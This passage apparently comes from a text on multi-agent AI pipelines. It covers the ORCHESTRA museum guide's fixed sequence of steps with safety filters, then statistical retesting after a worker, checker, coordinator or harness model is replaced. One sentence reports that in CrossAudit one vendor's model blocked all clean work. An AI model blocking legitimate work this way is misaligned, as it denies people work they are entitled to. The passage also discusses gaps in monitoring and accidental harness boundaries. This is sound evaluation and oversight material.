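Another design fixes the order of work and lets developers replace the model at each step. Bellver-Soler, Ramos-Varela and colleagues (2026), in *ORCHESTRA*, describe a museum guide in which an ordinary program, the Manager, sends each spoken question through the same sequence:

1. One model turns the speech into text.
2. A safety filter examines the text.
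3. Another model estimates the visitor's mood.
4. A search program finds information about the exhibits.
5. A language model writes the answer and may use a few tools, such as a floor plan.
6. The safety filter examines the answer.
7. If the visitor wants speech, a voice model reads the answer aloud.

Each part runs in its own container and uses the same kind of interface and message format. Bellver-Soler and colleagues therefore call the models "entirely pluggable", meaning that a developer can replace one without changing the Manager. This is plausible for the connections between parts, because a new speech recogniser only has to return its text in the expected format.

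However, they report no swap and no measurements, and the system is not public. Their monitoring covers speed, failures and blocked content, but does not automatically test whether an answer is true. If a new language model credited paintings to the wrong artists, the dashboards could look the same as before. The system also deletes its anonymised logs after 30 days, so they would not be available for an audit a year later.

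The fixed sequence guarantees that a new model can't skip the safety filter, which is an advantage over a model that chooses its own steps. But it is also less flexible, as with Bernstein's scheduler. A new kind of task may require new code in the Manager, which makes ORCHESTRA's workflow harder to replace than its models.

### What a new model invalidates

A brief that works well is partly adapted to one model, because developers add a sentence wherever that model goes wrong and nothing where it happens to go right, as with the main outcome in `spec.md`. TeamBench could mix models from three vendors under one harness, so combining them is technically easy. But in CrossAudit, two vendors' models applied the same rule so differently that one of them blocked all clean work.

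Earlier error estimates don't carry over either. If 85 random rows from last year's table were all correct, that is evidence about last year's workers, so the group needs a new sample for this year's table. A random sample of a finished table is valid however many models produced the rows, but it may be too small to show that each model's error rate is acceptable. If the group changes models after 250 of the 500 rows, it needs 77 randomly sampled rows from each half, all correct, to show that both halves are within the 3% limit. That is 154 rows in total instead of 85.

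The run record allows a cheaper comparison. The new model can extract rows from reports that the old model has already processed, and a program can list the rows that differ. A person then has to read only those reports. Let $b$ be the number of rows that only the old model got right, $c$ the number that only the new model got right, and $n$ the number of reports. The difference between the error rates is

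$$e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}} = \frac{b - c}{n}$$

Rows that both models got right or both got wrong don't affect the difference in their error rates. Suppose 12 of 200 rows differ. Reading those 12 reports takes a person 72 minutes, compared with 20 hours for all 200. If the old model was right in seven, the new one in four and neither in one, the new model's error rate in this sample is $3/200$, or 1.5 percentage points, higher. That difference is too small to show which model is better, but a large deterioration is unlikely. The comparison requires the old rows as the workers delivered them, before any repairs, and it can't reveal errors that both models share.

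Replacing the checker changes the upper bound on the error rate that a clean sample supports. After 85 approvals in a row, that bound is about 3.9% if the checker catches 90% of bad rows and about 7% if it catches 50%. Replacing the worker can also lower the detection rate of an unchanged checker, especially if the two now run on the same model.

| What changed | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Worker's model | Reports with known answers; a new random sample; the checker's detection rate on the new worker's kinds of error |
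| Checker's model | Planted errors and correct rows, to measure both misses and false alarms |
| Coordinator's model | A person's reading of the specification and briefs; comparison of the table with a few rows made by hand |
| Harness | An attempt at every forbidden action; comparison of the log with a list of expected events; reports with known answers |

A new harness requires rerunning the tests with known answers, because the harness controls what text each instance receives and the same model may perform differently. The forbidden actions also need to be retested, because some boundaries exist only by accident. In an earlier version of Xi's financial system, the persona didn't affect the audited procedure, but only because nobody had connected the two. When Xi connected them, the procedure's output changed in every round. A new harness could make such a connection unintentionally.

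Separating roles can reduce the retesting needed when a model is replaced, since changing the worker's model doesn't require retesting the harness's permissions. With a single agent, replacing the model changes planning, extraction and approval all at once. But if a pipeline uses three different models, a vendor could retire any of them.

A provider can also replace a model without telling its users, so the group should run some of its known reports at the start of every job, even if it has changed nothing. A fall in accuracy would show that last month's estimates no longer apply, although it would not reveal the cause.
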